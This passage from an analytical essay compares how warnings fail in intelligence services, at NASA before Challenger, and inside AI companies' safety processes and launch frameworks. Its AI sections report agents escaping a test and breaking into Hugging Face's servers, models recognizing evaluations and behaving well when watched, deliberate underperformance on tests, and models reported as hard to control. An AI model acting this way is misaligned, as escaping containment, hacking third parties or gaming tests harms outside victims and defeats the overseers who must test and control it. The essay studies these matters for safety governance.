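Israel's inquiries agree that a lack of information was not the main problem. A committee under Sami Turgeman, a retired general, reviewed the military's own investigations. It found six causes, including a lack of engagement with "Jericho Wall" and a flawed organizational culture, according to Israel National News. Another retired general, Roni Numa, leads a separate inquiry into how the military handled that plan. In July 2026 he was still asking why the military had failed to understand plans "placed at our doorstep" for nearly a decade, according to Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026). He also criticized units that had thought speech-to-text software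 could replace people who knew Arabic and the culture.

Numa's mandate covers only the military, so the inquiry cannot settle what politicians knew or did. The Jerusalem Post points out that Eyal Zamir, the chief of staff who set up the inquiry, may also be one of its subjects because he once led Southern Command. A state commission could examine both the military and the politicians, but Helm (2026) notes in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* that Israel still had none on the third anniversary of the attack.

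### Challenger and the launch schedule

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. Rubber stiffens in the cold and seals more slowly, and the night before the launch was unusually cold for Florida.

That evening, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, told NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature at which the joints had flown. Larry Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall center, asked if they wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol broke off the call to confer. Two engineers repeated their objections, and then a senior executive told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund and three other managers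 voted to launch.

The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. It also criticized the pressure created by NASA's ambitious flight schedule. The officials who gave final approval did not know about the engineers' objections, because Marshall's managers considered the matter settled and did not report it to them.

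In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan disagrees with this account, in which managers overrode engineers under pressure. Engineers first found a damaged O-ring after the second shuttle flight, in November 1981. The design did not allow for any damage, but the shuttle had come home safely, and engineers and managers together worked out why they could tolerate the damage. They did the same when worse damage appeared. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. Without anyone breaking a rule or knowingly risking lives, a group can get used to an anomaly in small steps, each of which seems reasonable after the last, until it accepts something it would have rejected at the start.

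The two accounts lead to different predictions. If managers were overriding engineers, the objections should come from engineers, grow as the damage gets worse, and fail mostly when the schedule is tight. If both groups had normalized the damage, they should have approved earlier flights together, whether or not the schedule was tight. Objections should then come from newcomers, or arise when conditions fall outside the range everyone is used to.

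The evidence from before 1986 mostly favors Vaughan. Thiokol's engineers supported flight after flight. Richard Cook, a budget analyst who had been at NASA for only a few weeks, wrote one of the starkest memos about the seals in July 1985, though he said he had learned of the danger from engineers there. That month Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his company that a failure could cost lives, which suggests he had not grown used to the damage. But he asked for a team to fix the joint and did not ask NASA to stop flying. Thiokol's engineers firmly objected to a launch only when faced with record cold, as Vaughan would expect.

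Pressure from a customer explains the half-hour break better than Vaughan's account does. The company changed its answer without any new data, and the engineers who had objected had no vote. Vaughan's history does help explain why the engineers' case looked so weak. They had not asked for such a temperature limit before, and their charts showed gas leaking past a seal at 75°F as well as at 53°F. They had also left out the flights without damage. When the commission included those flights, the pattern was clear: all four launches at 63°F or below had damaged seals, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above.

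### Can bureaucracy explain everything?

Bureaucratic politics doesn't explain what happens to warnings if we credit the channels whenever a warning gets through and blame bureaucracy whenever one doesn't. Krasner (1972), in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, made a similar complaint about Allison's theory that officials' positions follow from the departments they represent. During the Cuban missile crisis the generals urged force, as the theory predicts, but the secretary of defense was much less inclined to use it, and several important advisers had no department to defend. Allison allowed for such cases by adding that officials also have national and personal motives, but with that addition almost any position fits the theory.

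Krasner also thinks presidents have more control than the theory implies. They choose their advisers and can demand options on any subject they care about, so departments get their way mainly where the president isn't paying attention. If so, blaming the bureaucracy excuses leaders too easily. A leader who says nobody told him may be right, but he also benefits from saying so, and it is fair to ask what he did to find out.

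Bureaucratic politics can be tested as an explanation for what happened to a particular warning. It fails if records show that the warning promptly reached someone with authority, at its original strength, and still changed nothing. Drafts from successive levels can show whether the wording softened. Other warnings sent through the same channels offer a useful comparison. Israel's General Staff saw Hamas's rockets as the main threat from Gaza, and most intelligence resources went to that threat. If warnings about rockets rose quickly through the same ranks that stopped "Jericho Wall", the channels were working, and the officers' beliefs were the main obstacle.

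If people in the same job take opposite sides, their jobs can't fully explain their views. Lund's change of mind at Thiokol, after a colleague told him to think like a manager, closely fits the idea that people's views depend on their jobs. But Allan McDonald, who directed the company's booster project, was also a manager, and he refused to sign the recommendation to launch.

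## How close analysts should be to the people they warn

An analyst who works beside the minister can deliver a warning directly, without going through a chain of superiors. But seeing the minister every day also teaches the analyst which conclusions are unwelcome, and the analyst may start to avoid them. American intelligence officers have argued since the 1940s about how close analysts should be to policymakers.

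### Kent, Kendall and Gates

Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who had worked in wartime intelligence, framed the debate in *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy* (1949). He wanted analysts to be close enough to policymakers to get guidance from them, but not so close that they lost their objectivity. The best reason for keeping some distance is that people who help choose a policy have a stake in it, and have to admit their own mistake to report that it is failing. A president already has plenty of advisers who want the policy to work and gains little from another. Kent thought it more dangerous for analysts to be too far from policymakers than too close, though people tend to remember him as the advocate of distance.

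Willmoore Kendall, a political scientist who had also worked in intelligence, reviewed the book the same year and thought Kent had misunderstood the job. In Kendall's view, Kent's analysts tried to predict events as if the United States could only watch them happen, whereas leaders want to know what they can change. For instance, the chance of an invasion may depend on whether the president sends ships. An analyst who doesn't know the president is considering this can't give a useful estimate, however objective.

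Robert Gates, who ran the CIA's analysis in the 1980s and later the whole agency, reached a similar view after working at the White House, where he saw how little officials used intelligence. He argued that analysts could not be relevant or timely unless they knew what policymakers were trying to do and how they made decisions. His career also shows the risk of being close to policymakers. At his Senate confirmation hearings in 1991, former colleagues accused him of slanting analysis of the Soviet Union to suit his boss, William Casey. Gates denied it, and the Senate confirmed him.

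The two sides mostly disagree about whether decision-makers are more likely to leave a good warning unused or to welcome a bad one. Closeness can even seem to remove the warning–response gap, because if analysts tone down a warning to suit the minister, there is no longer an accurate warning for the minister to ignore.

### How analysis bends

Politicization is the bending of analysis to fit what decision-makers want to hear, either because they press for it or because analysts anticipate what they want. Joshua Rovner's *Fixing the Facts* (2011) defines it more narrowly, as an attempt to manipulate intelligence so that it reflects policy preferences. Rovner distinguishes direct pressure, such as telling analysts what to conclude or replacing them, from indirect pressure, such as hinting at the desired answer or repeating a question until the answer changes. He expects leaders to apply pressure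 when they have publicly committed to a controversial policy and need intelligence to win over doubters. In 1967, for example, while President Johnson was telling Americans that the Vietnam War was going well, the CIA gave in to the military and left part-time militia out of its count of enemy forces, which kept the total down.

Robert Jervis, in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), pays more attention to a bias that analysts may not notice in themselves. They want both to please policymakers and to meet professional standards. Choosing between the two is painful, and they can avoid it by coming to believe that the evidence supports the policy. Nobody has to threaten them, and they can truthfully deny having felt any pressure.

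The American estimate of Iraq's weapons shows why the definition matters. In September 2002, while the Bush administration was making the case for war, senators asked the intelligence agencies for a formal estimate. The agencies wrote it in under three weeks. They concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program, though the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear program. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles.

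Rovner compares assessments of Iraq over time. In 2000 the agencies had seen no major steps to restart its nuclear program and hedged much of what they said about its other weapons. Their judgements became far more confident as the administration built its case, and Rovner thinks the new evidence was too thin to explain the change. That evidence included the discovery in 2001 that Iraq was buying aluminum tubes. The CIA thought the tubes were for enriching uranium, but Energy Department experts correctly disagreed.

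Jervis instead points out that intelligence services in France and Germany also believed Iraq had some banned weapons, though their governments opposed the war. He adds that the administration pushed especially hard for evidence that Iraq was working with al-Qaeda, but the CIA largely resisted. If pressure had dictated the conclusions, the CIA should have given way there first.

A Senate committee in 2004 and a presidential commission in 2005 found no evidence that officials had pressured analysts into changing their judgements. But both inquiries relied heavily on asking the analysts, who could report threats but not a bias they could not see in themselves. The commission conceded that the atmosphere had not encouraged skepticism. Jervis's comparisons suggest that the agencies would have concluded that Iraq had the weapons even without political influence, while Rovner's comparison suggests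 that politics made them surer than they should have been. The evidence for politicization is therefore weak if the term covers only deliberate manipulation, but fairly good if it also covers analysts anticipating what officials want to hear.

### The dismissals of 2025

Two dismissals in 2025 gave American analysts more obvious reasons to worry about reaching unwelcome conclusions. In May, Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, removed Mike Collins, the acting chair of the National Intelligence Council, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. The council, which writes the intelligence agencies' joint estimates, had found in April that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the gang Tren de Aragua. That finding undercut President Trump's legal grounds for deporting alleged members. Gabbard's office said she was ending the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence.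 But the *New York Times* reported emails in which her acting chief of staff had asked for changes to the assessment so that nobody could use it against Gabbard or the president.

In August, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. The reason given was a loss of confidence. In a preliminary report leaked two months earlier, the agency had said that American air strikes set Iran's nuclear program back by only a few months, whereas Trump had said they "obliterated" it.

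Collins's case is stronger evidence of pressure because of the emails. Kruse might have lost his job anyway, since the administration removed several other senior officers that year who had produced no such report. The effect on other analysts depends less on the real reason than on what they believe it was, and those who think Kruse lost his job over an unwelcome report have a reason to soften their next one.

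### How hard to push

Henry Kissinger supposedly told an intelligence officer, "You warned me, but you did not convince me." The remark makes persuasion the warner's responsibility. Meyer and colleagues, who treat warnings as attempts to persuade, would partly agree, because a warner who knows what the recipient already believes can choose better evidence. Grønning and Stenslie limit that responsibility, since they accept an informed choice to do nothing. Another argument for this limit is democratic: voters chose the minister, not the analyst, to weigh costs against dangers.

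In practice, how far an analyst should push depends on what the minister believes. A minister who thinks the harm much less likely than the analyst does may still need persuading. If they agree on the odds but the minister would rather take the risk, an analyst who keeps pushing is arguing about policy.

Analysts who push too hard for action can become less accurate. Suppose an analyst reports ten dangers to an executive who acts only when the chance of harm is at least 40 percent. Eight of the dangers have a 20 percent chance of happening, and two have a 60 percent chance. If the analyst reports this honestly, the executive acts on two. If the analyst thinks all ten deserve action and calls each of them 60 percent likely, the executive at first acts on all ten. But on average only 28 percent of the dangers will happen. Once the executive works that out, he reads the analyst's "60 percent"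 as 28 percent and ignores all ten dangers, including the two he would have acted on if the analyst had been honest.

Analysts may be tempted to exaggerate because it can correct for an executive who waits for too high a probability before acting. If acting at a 10 percent probability would be better for everyone affected, inflating the numbers does some good for a while. But the analyst will later have to defend the inflated claim, however the evidence changes.

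In December 2002, according to the journalist Bob Woodward, President Bush found a CIA presentation on Iraq's weapons unconvincing, and CIA director George Tenet assured him that the case was a "slam dunk". Tenet later said he meant only that they could improve the public presentation. In Woodward's account, Tenet answered a reasonable doubt with confidence the evidence could not support, while in Tenet's own account he was helping the president sell a war.

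### Exit and voice at AI companies

Safety staff at an AI company face the same dilemma. If they sit with the product team, they hear about a launch early enough to object, but they soon come to treat the team's deadlines as their own. They can also resign and warn the public.

The economist Albert Hirschman studied that choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organization can leave it (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Hirschman worried that easy exit weakens voice, because the people who care most about quality, and would complain the loudest, tend to leave first. One of his examples was Nigeria's state railways, which lost their most demanding customers, the people most likely to force an improvement, once trucks became an alternative. Hirschman added that nobody can fully leave an organization whose failures harm everyone. A researcher who quits OpenAI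 still has to live with what OpenAI builds, and so has a reason to keep complaining from outside.

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment (making models behave as people intend), tried voice and then exit. When he resigned in May 2024, he said he had disagreed with the company's leaders "for quite some time" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", Fortune (2024) reported. That August, Daniel Kokotajlo, another former researcher, said resignations had decimated the staff working on the dangers of future, more general AI. Fortune (2024) listed eight people who had left, besides Leike and his co-lead, Ilya Sutskever. This looks like the loss of voice that Hirschman feared, although the list doesn't show how many left over safety or had objected before leaving.

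Outsiders learn more from a resignation when the person gives specific reasons for it. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) describes two resignations from the same week in February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, wrote that "the world is in peril" but did not specify why he was leaving. Zoë Hitzig of OpenAI objected to the company's advertising plans and to ChatGPT's potential for manipulating its users. Although Hitzig warned of a smaller danger, her warning was better because readers could tell what she wanted OpenAI to do differently.

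Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic that September attracted much more attention. Coxon had also worked at OpenAI, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), and he warned that AI could cause human extinction. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. Giving up the equity is good evidence that he meant it, though not that he was right, because Coxon, unlike a company warning about its own model, had nothing to sell. The reply from Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, is more useful for judging whether he was right. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet.

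Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81* that public attention to AI risk surged in the following days. The heads of leading AI companies were also calling for a slowdown at the time, so the surge can't be attributed to Coxon alone.

David Robinson left OpenAI in October 2026 after three and a half years. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), and he blamed the company's culture more than any missing rule. He argued in *The Atlantic* that OpenAI works by trial and error, releasing models and improving the safeguards when something goes wrong. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his conclusion that this method "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the models become more capable. His main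 example was an incident OpenAI had disclosed in July, when a swarm of its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Robinson wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, where layers of backup keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster.

OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*). This does not really answer Robinson, who would expect a company that learns by trial and error to improve its monitoring after a break-in. But outsiders can't easily check a claim about culture, and a company that was changing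 its culture would probably begin with measures like these.

### The case for leaving

In his open letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, called on safety-minded staff to quit. He says safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. If he is right, a researcher who makes a model slightly safer may also speed up its release.

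In the letter, Bengio also admits that he deceived himself for years, playing down the dangers because he wanted to keep doing the work he loved. He is making Kent's argument for distance after finding that he had been too close himself. He also quotes Coxon's description of colleagues who had accepted that the race would happen and just tried to make their own part of it safe. Hirschman saw the same thing in American officials who opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in government. The worse the policy became, the easier it was for them to believe that they had to stay and moderate it.

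People who leave can also speak more freely. Miles Brundage, a senior policy adviser, left OpenAI in 2024 on apparently good terms, saying he wanted more independence and freedom to publish.

Bengio has a stake in the answer because he founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build safer AI, and the letter invites readers to join that effort. That is a reason to check his argument, though someone with nothing to gain could make it equally well.

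### The case for staying

The main advantage of staying, as Bengio himself concedes, is that employees have far more information and resources than the public. They can see a worrying test result before a release, while there is still time to act on it. Companies also need people to run the tests. In the week that Robinson resigned, OpenAI canceled the launch of a new model because it had failed the company's own safety tests. A former employee can describe how the company used to work, but that knowledge goes out of date quickly when new models appear every few months.

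The company will also replace the people who leave, probably with people who worry less. Suppose a team has ten worried members, and each independently has a 20 percent chance of objecting to a dangerous release. The chance that at least one of them objects is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. If five leave, it falls to 67 percent, and if eight leave, to 36 percent. The first few departures lower the chance only slightly, and the public probably learns the most from them, since a tenth resignation letter seldom adds much to the first nine. A few resignations may therefore do more good than a mass walkout, unless the walkout would force the company to slow down.

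Employees who stay can still speak out. Hubinger agreed with Coxon in public while still leading alignment research at Anthropic. Only an employee can threaten to resign, and that threat can also make executives listen.

All this assumes that objections sometimes change what the company does. If executives have stopped listening, as Leike seems to have concluded, the company loses nothing when the objectors leave, and the public may gain something.

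### The three researchers OpenAI fired

An employee can also inform outsiders without leaving, for example by working with an independent auditor. Tomek Korbak did this at OpenAI. He was the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, while it investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI's request. At the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed him and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

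The *Wall Street Journal* broke the story on 1 October. OpenAI fired the three researchers, although it said it had "parted ways" with them, and some later accounts make it sound as if they left voluntarily over a leak. The leak is an allegation. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that people who spoke to the *Journal* said the researchers had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. In its statement, OpenAI said only that they had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) notes that the company did not say what the information was. OpenAI later told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a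 pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the firings to METR or to the break-in.

The three gave different accounts of what they had been told. Korbak said that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, which was his job. Wang said the stated reason was that she had looked at an executive's email. She said she had received access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but it never did. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter, they denied leaking concerns about a new model to the press and said that their dismissal was making colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

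A company has to be able to enforce its rules on confidential information, even against safety staff, and OpenAI may have a good case that it has not published. It would help to know whether it has dismissed people who didn't work on safety for similar breaches. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to restrict METR's access, which METR will be able to confirm or deny. The dismissals may do damage inside the company before then, because until OpenAI tells its staff which rules the three broke, anyone who works with an outside auditor is safest saying as little as possible.

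## Who warns and who decides inside an AI company

Employees willing to report a danger still have to reach someone with the authority to act on it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that sets out who has this authority. At all three companies, the people who test a model cannot stop its launch themselves.

### Who can stop a launch

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff test each new frontier model and report to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company. The group judges how dangerous the model is and whether the safeguards are good enough, then recommends what to do. The chief executive or their delegate decides. The group can't hold up a launch by withholding its recommendation, because the leadership may decide without it. The leadership also appoints the group's members to one-year terms. A board committee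 can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

These rules may soon change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company is rewriting the framework. In September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said it was still working on rules for this.

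Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in-house experts assess the dangers and draft a Risk Report every three to six months. Colleagues criticize the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The policy has no rule for what happens if they disagree. The two normally inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, only after approving the report. The board and the trust must approve it themselves if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway.

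Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives the decision to an internal governance body. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, this body must approve a documented safety case (a structured argument that the risks are acceptable) before the company can release a model broadly. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the latest version, calls the governance section thin and finds little accountability to anyone outside the company.

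There is a reasonable case for letting an executive make the final decision. Safety staff with a veto might object to almost everything, because they would lose little from a delay. A bigger weakness at OpenAI is that the decision-maker appoints the advisers, who may learn which recommendations are unwelcome. Outsiders also can't easily check who does the assessments. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

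### Hazards that no framework lists

OpenAI's framework tracks three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI adds a danger to the list only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. "Measurable" means testers can find or build a test that closely tracks the harm.

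A newly noticed hazard will often fail the measurability condition because nobody has had time to build a test for it. OpenAI has a second list for dangers that don't meet all five conditions, such as models deliberately underperforming in tests. It mainly promises more research on these, though some also lead to stricter safeguards for models that are dangerous in other ways. The Safety Advisory Group can fast-track a report if a severe risk develops suddenly.

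OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of dangers in April 2025 because it did not fit the definition of severe harm. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that this was a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming. The danger has since returned as "harmful manipulation" in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law. The framework also covers much smaller disasters, from about 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. An employee who warns about manipulation before a launch can therefore cite a recognized category of risk, but probably has no test result that would stop the launch.

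Anthropic's policy covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and AI that automates research. In each Risk Report, the company must explain how it chose which dangers to assess, so readers can ask why one is missing. Staff can report possible breaches of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation. It is unclear whether they could use this channel to report a hazard the policy doesn't list, since such a hazard is not necessarily a breach. Anthropic (2026) says it can pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, so it could respond to an unlisted hazard, but it has not promised to.

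Google DeepMind (2025) describes a process for systematically identifying risks and explicitly deciding whether they are acceptable. The process could catch a new hazard if the people running it hear about the hazard.

### When a rival releases something riskier

An executive who receives an accurate warning may reply that a competitor has already released something worse. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a highly dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer.

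If every company adopted the same clause, the last condition would let each lower its safeguards until they were just above those of the least careful developer. Preventing this would depend mostly on the condition on overall risk, which each company judges for itself.

Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next danger level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with one set of measures that it plans to take whatever others do and another that it recommends to the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace.

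Anthropic promises to delay in two situations involving a model that could automate AI research. If it clearly has the lead, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses that lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong protections, it will wait until it can match them. The most likely situation is probably that several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic has made no promise to delay in that case.

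Google DeepMind makes a narrower point, in ConductAtlas's summary, that its security measures bring their full benefit only if the industry adopts them broadly.

When a rival's model is already available, the risk added by releasing a second one depends on who would misuse each. Suppose each model on its own would create a 10 percent chance of a serious attack this year. If the same attackers would use whichever model was available, releasing the second adds almost nothing. If the models would help different attackers who act independently, the chance rises to 19 percent. An executive who cites a rival's model to justify a release should be able to say which case applies.

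### Why the gap may keep coming back

The argument that AI companies will keep neglecting accurate warnings has four premises: delaying a launch immediately costs the company money; the harm is uncertain, comes later and falls mostly on other people; those who warn cannot stop a launch; and rivals gain when the company waits. If all four are true, an executive can believe a warning and still serve the company best by launching, and the same will be true of the next model.

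Delaying a release is expensive, and so are the safeguards that might make a delay unnecessary. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring takes about 20 percent more computing. But a company that postpones a release can often keep using the model internally, for example to write code, so it loses only part of the model's value. This doesn't help if the warning is that the model is dangerous inside the company. Companies do sometimes accept the expense of a delay. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August 2026.

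The harm may also fall on the company. A model that escapes control can damage its developer's own systems first, and a visible accident can bring lawsuits and drive away customers. This objection is good for accidents that a court could trace to one company, but weaker for very large disasters. If a company worth $500 billion causes $5 trillion in damage, its owners bear at most a tenth of the loss, so in the cost-loss model their action threshold is at least ten times too high.

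Safety staff have no formal power to stop a launch, but people without a veto can still change a decision. Edwin Layton could not order ships to Midway, yet Nimitz sent three carriers there because of his forecast. AI companies also depend on a small number of researchers who are hard to replace, which gives those researchers influence. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) described elite researchers leading a revolt at their own companies. Junior testers have much less influence, though they may be the first to see a problem.

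A rival gains from a company's delay only if it is close behind and either can launch safely or doesn't care about safety. Companies build their models in similar ways, so a flaw that one company finds may delay the others too, if it tells them. The claim that delaying a launch helps rivals is most convincing when companies are at nearly the same stage and each keeps its test results secret.

The four premises make a recurring gap likely, but they don't imply that companies will ignore every warning. They predict that executives will respond to dangers that could wreck their own servers or land them in court, and neglect slow harms that nobody can trace to a single company. If executives neglect both about equally, incentives are probably not the main cause. More likely explanations are that executives are unwilling to change their minds or that warnings don't reach them.

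### How this differs from state intelligence

Safety staff at an AI company can give a model the same task a thousand times, then change one detail and try again, whereas Israeli analysts in 1973 could not rerun Egypt's military exercise to test whether it would lead to war. Many of the executives who receive the results are former researchers who can judge the evidence themselves. The danger also comes from the company's own product, so the company can nearly always do something about it. Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that whether developers lose control of a model depends partly on whether they are "willing (or required)" to hold it back.

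Warnings are harder to accept when the company created the hazard, because executives have to admit that they built something unsafe. Sherman Kent wanted analysts to keep some distance from the policies they assessed, but safety staff work for the company that makes the product, and they may own shares in it. Suppose an engineer holds $5 million in shares and a delay would lower their value by 2 percent. If her warning causes the delay, she loses $100,000. Anthropic's policy addresses this conflict for external reviewers of Risk Reports, who may not have any financial interest in the company, but it has no such rule for the in-house experts who write the reports. Shares would also fall after a disaster, so equity can make staff more careful too, though mainly about harm that would hurt the company.

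Testing is also less reliable if a model can tell it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one of its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam has said models are getting better at working out when someone is watching, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks*.

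Evaluation awareness makes a passed test less reassuring, but it gives executives little reason to dismiss a failed one. Suppose, for example, that one model in five is dangerous, and that a test fails 90 percent of dangerous models and 5 percent of safe ones. A model that passes has less than a 3 percent chance of being dangerous. Now suppose that dangerous models recognize the test half the time and behave well when they do. The test then catches only 45 percent of them, and a model that passes has about a 13 percent chance of being dangerous. A model that fails is still probably dangerous, although the chance drops from 82 to 69 percent.

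### What insiders told Axios

In November 2026, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said that many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Insiders also debated whether to keep future models internal for good.

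Researchers and other employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. Several said executives no longer understood how serious the risks were. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if that hurt the company. It added that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

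Putting profits first comes from incentives, while losing touch suggests a closed mind. Mills doesn't describe a specific warning that an executive received and rejected, so the account can't show which failure is more common, or that either has happened. Two dozen people are also a small share of the staff at two large companies, and worried employees have more reason than contented ones to talk to a reporter.

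Much of the split looks like honest disagreement. The insiders disagree about whether the control problem is fixable, and an executive who continues training models may agree with the more hopeful ones. Leaders of both companies have publicly acknowledged the risks. Six days after the Axios report, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause is hard to explain if leaders simply disregard the warnings, though it doesn't satisfy employees who want training to stop. Wishful thinking may still play a part, because the company's value depends on the problem being fixable.

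### A hypothetical warning, six weeks before launch

The following case is invented. Six weeks before an AI company launches a new model, an engineer called Lena simulates 1,000 hospitals, each using a copy of the model to order supplies. When she adds a false rumor of a drug shortage, the copies all stock up at once in 6 of 20 runs and cause a real shortage. This never happens with the previous model. No framework lists the hazard, which involves no weapon or cyberattack, and every copy is doing what its hospital asked.

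Lena has a signal, but it may never become a warning, because hospital supplies are not her job and a delay would lower the value of her shares. If she does raise it, she should write a page describing the harm, the simulation and its weak points. The page should also give her estimate of a 15 percent chance of a serious shortage in the first year, and ask for someone else to repeat the simulation within a week.

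Lena's manager has to decide where to send her page, and bureaucratic politics could stop it there. The weapons testers and the security team can each reasonably say that it isn't their problem. Whoever writes the weekly summary may change "causes drug shortages" to "unusual ordering behavior". A good manager finds one person to take responsibility by the next day and forwards Lena's page unedited, with any doubts in a separate note. If the manager does nothing, Lena needs another route. At OpenAI, she might go to the outside assessors who now work on site, since the protocols in the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provide for discussions with employees.

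Five weeks before launch, the page reaches the testers. They are busy with the tests the framework requires and may discount a warning from outside their team. The model may also recognize the simulation and order calmly, so the testers should use realistic order records. They should also do enough runs to check Lena's estimate. Suppose they also arrive at 15 percent.

The company's safety advisers meet with three weeks left. They have heard three false alarms this year and may be tired of them. They could also dismiss the hazard because it meets none of the conditions for tracking. Neither is a reason to think the estimate is wrong. OpenAI asks its advisory group to make recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive" as possible, which is sensible here. The advisers should look for something less disruptive than postponing the launch, such as requiring a person to approve large drug orders.

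The chief executive now has a choice between postponing the launch for a month, which would cost $60 million, and the approval rule, which would cost $5 million. Suppose a shortage would do $3 billion in harm and either measure would avert 80 percent of it, or $2.4 billion. For society as a whole, postponing is worthwhile if the chance of a shortage is above 2.5 percent. But if the company would bear only 5 percent of the harm, postponing is worthwhile for the company only if the chance is above 50 percent, while the approval rule is worthwhile above about 4 percent. If the chance is 15 percent, an executive who considers only the company's losses should refuse to postpone but accept the rule.

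A rival's launch that same week may still tempt the executive to skip the rule. Whatever the decision, the executive should write down the estimate and reasons behind it, and what would change it. Refusing both measures could be a good decision if, for example, nearly all hospitals already check large orders by hand.

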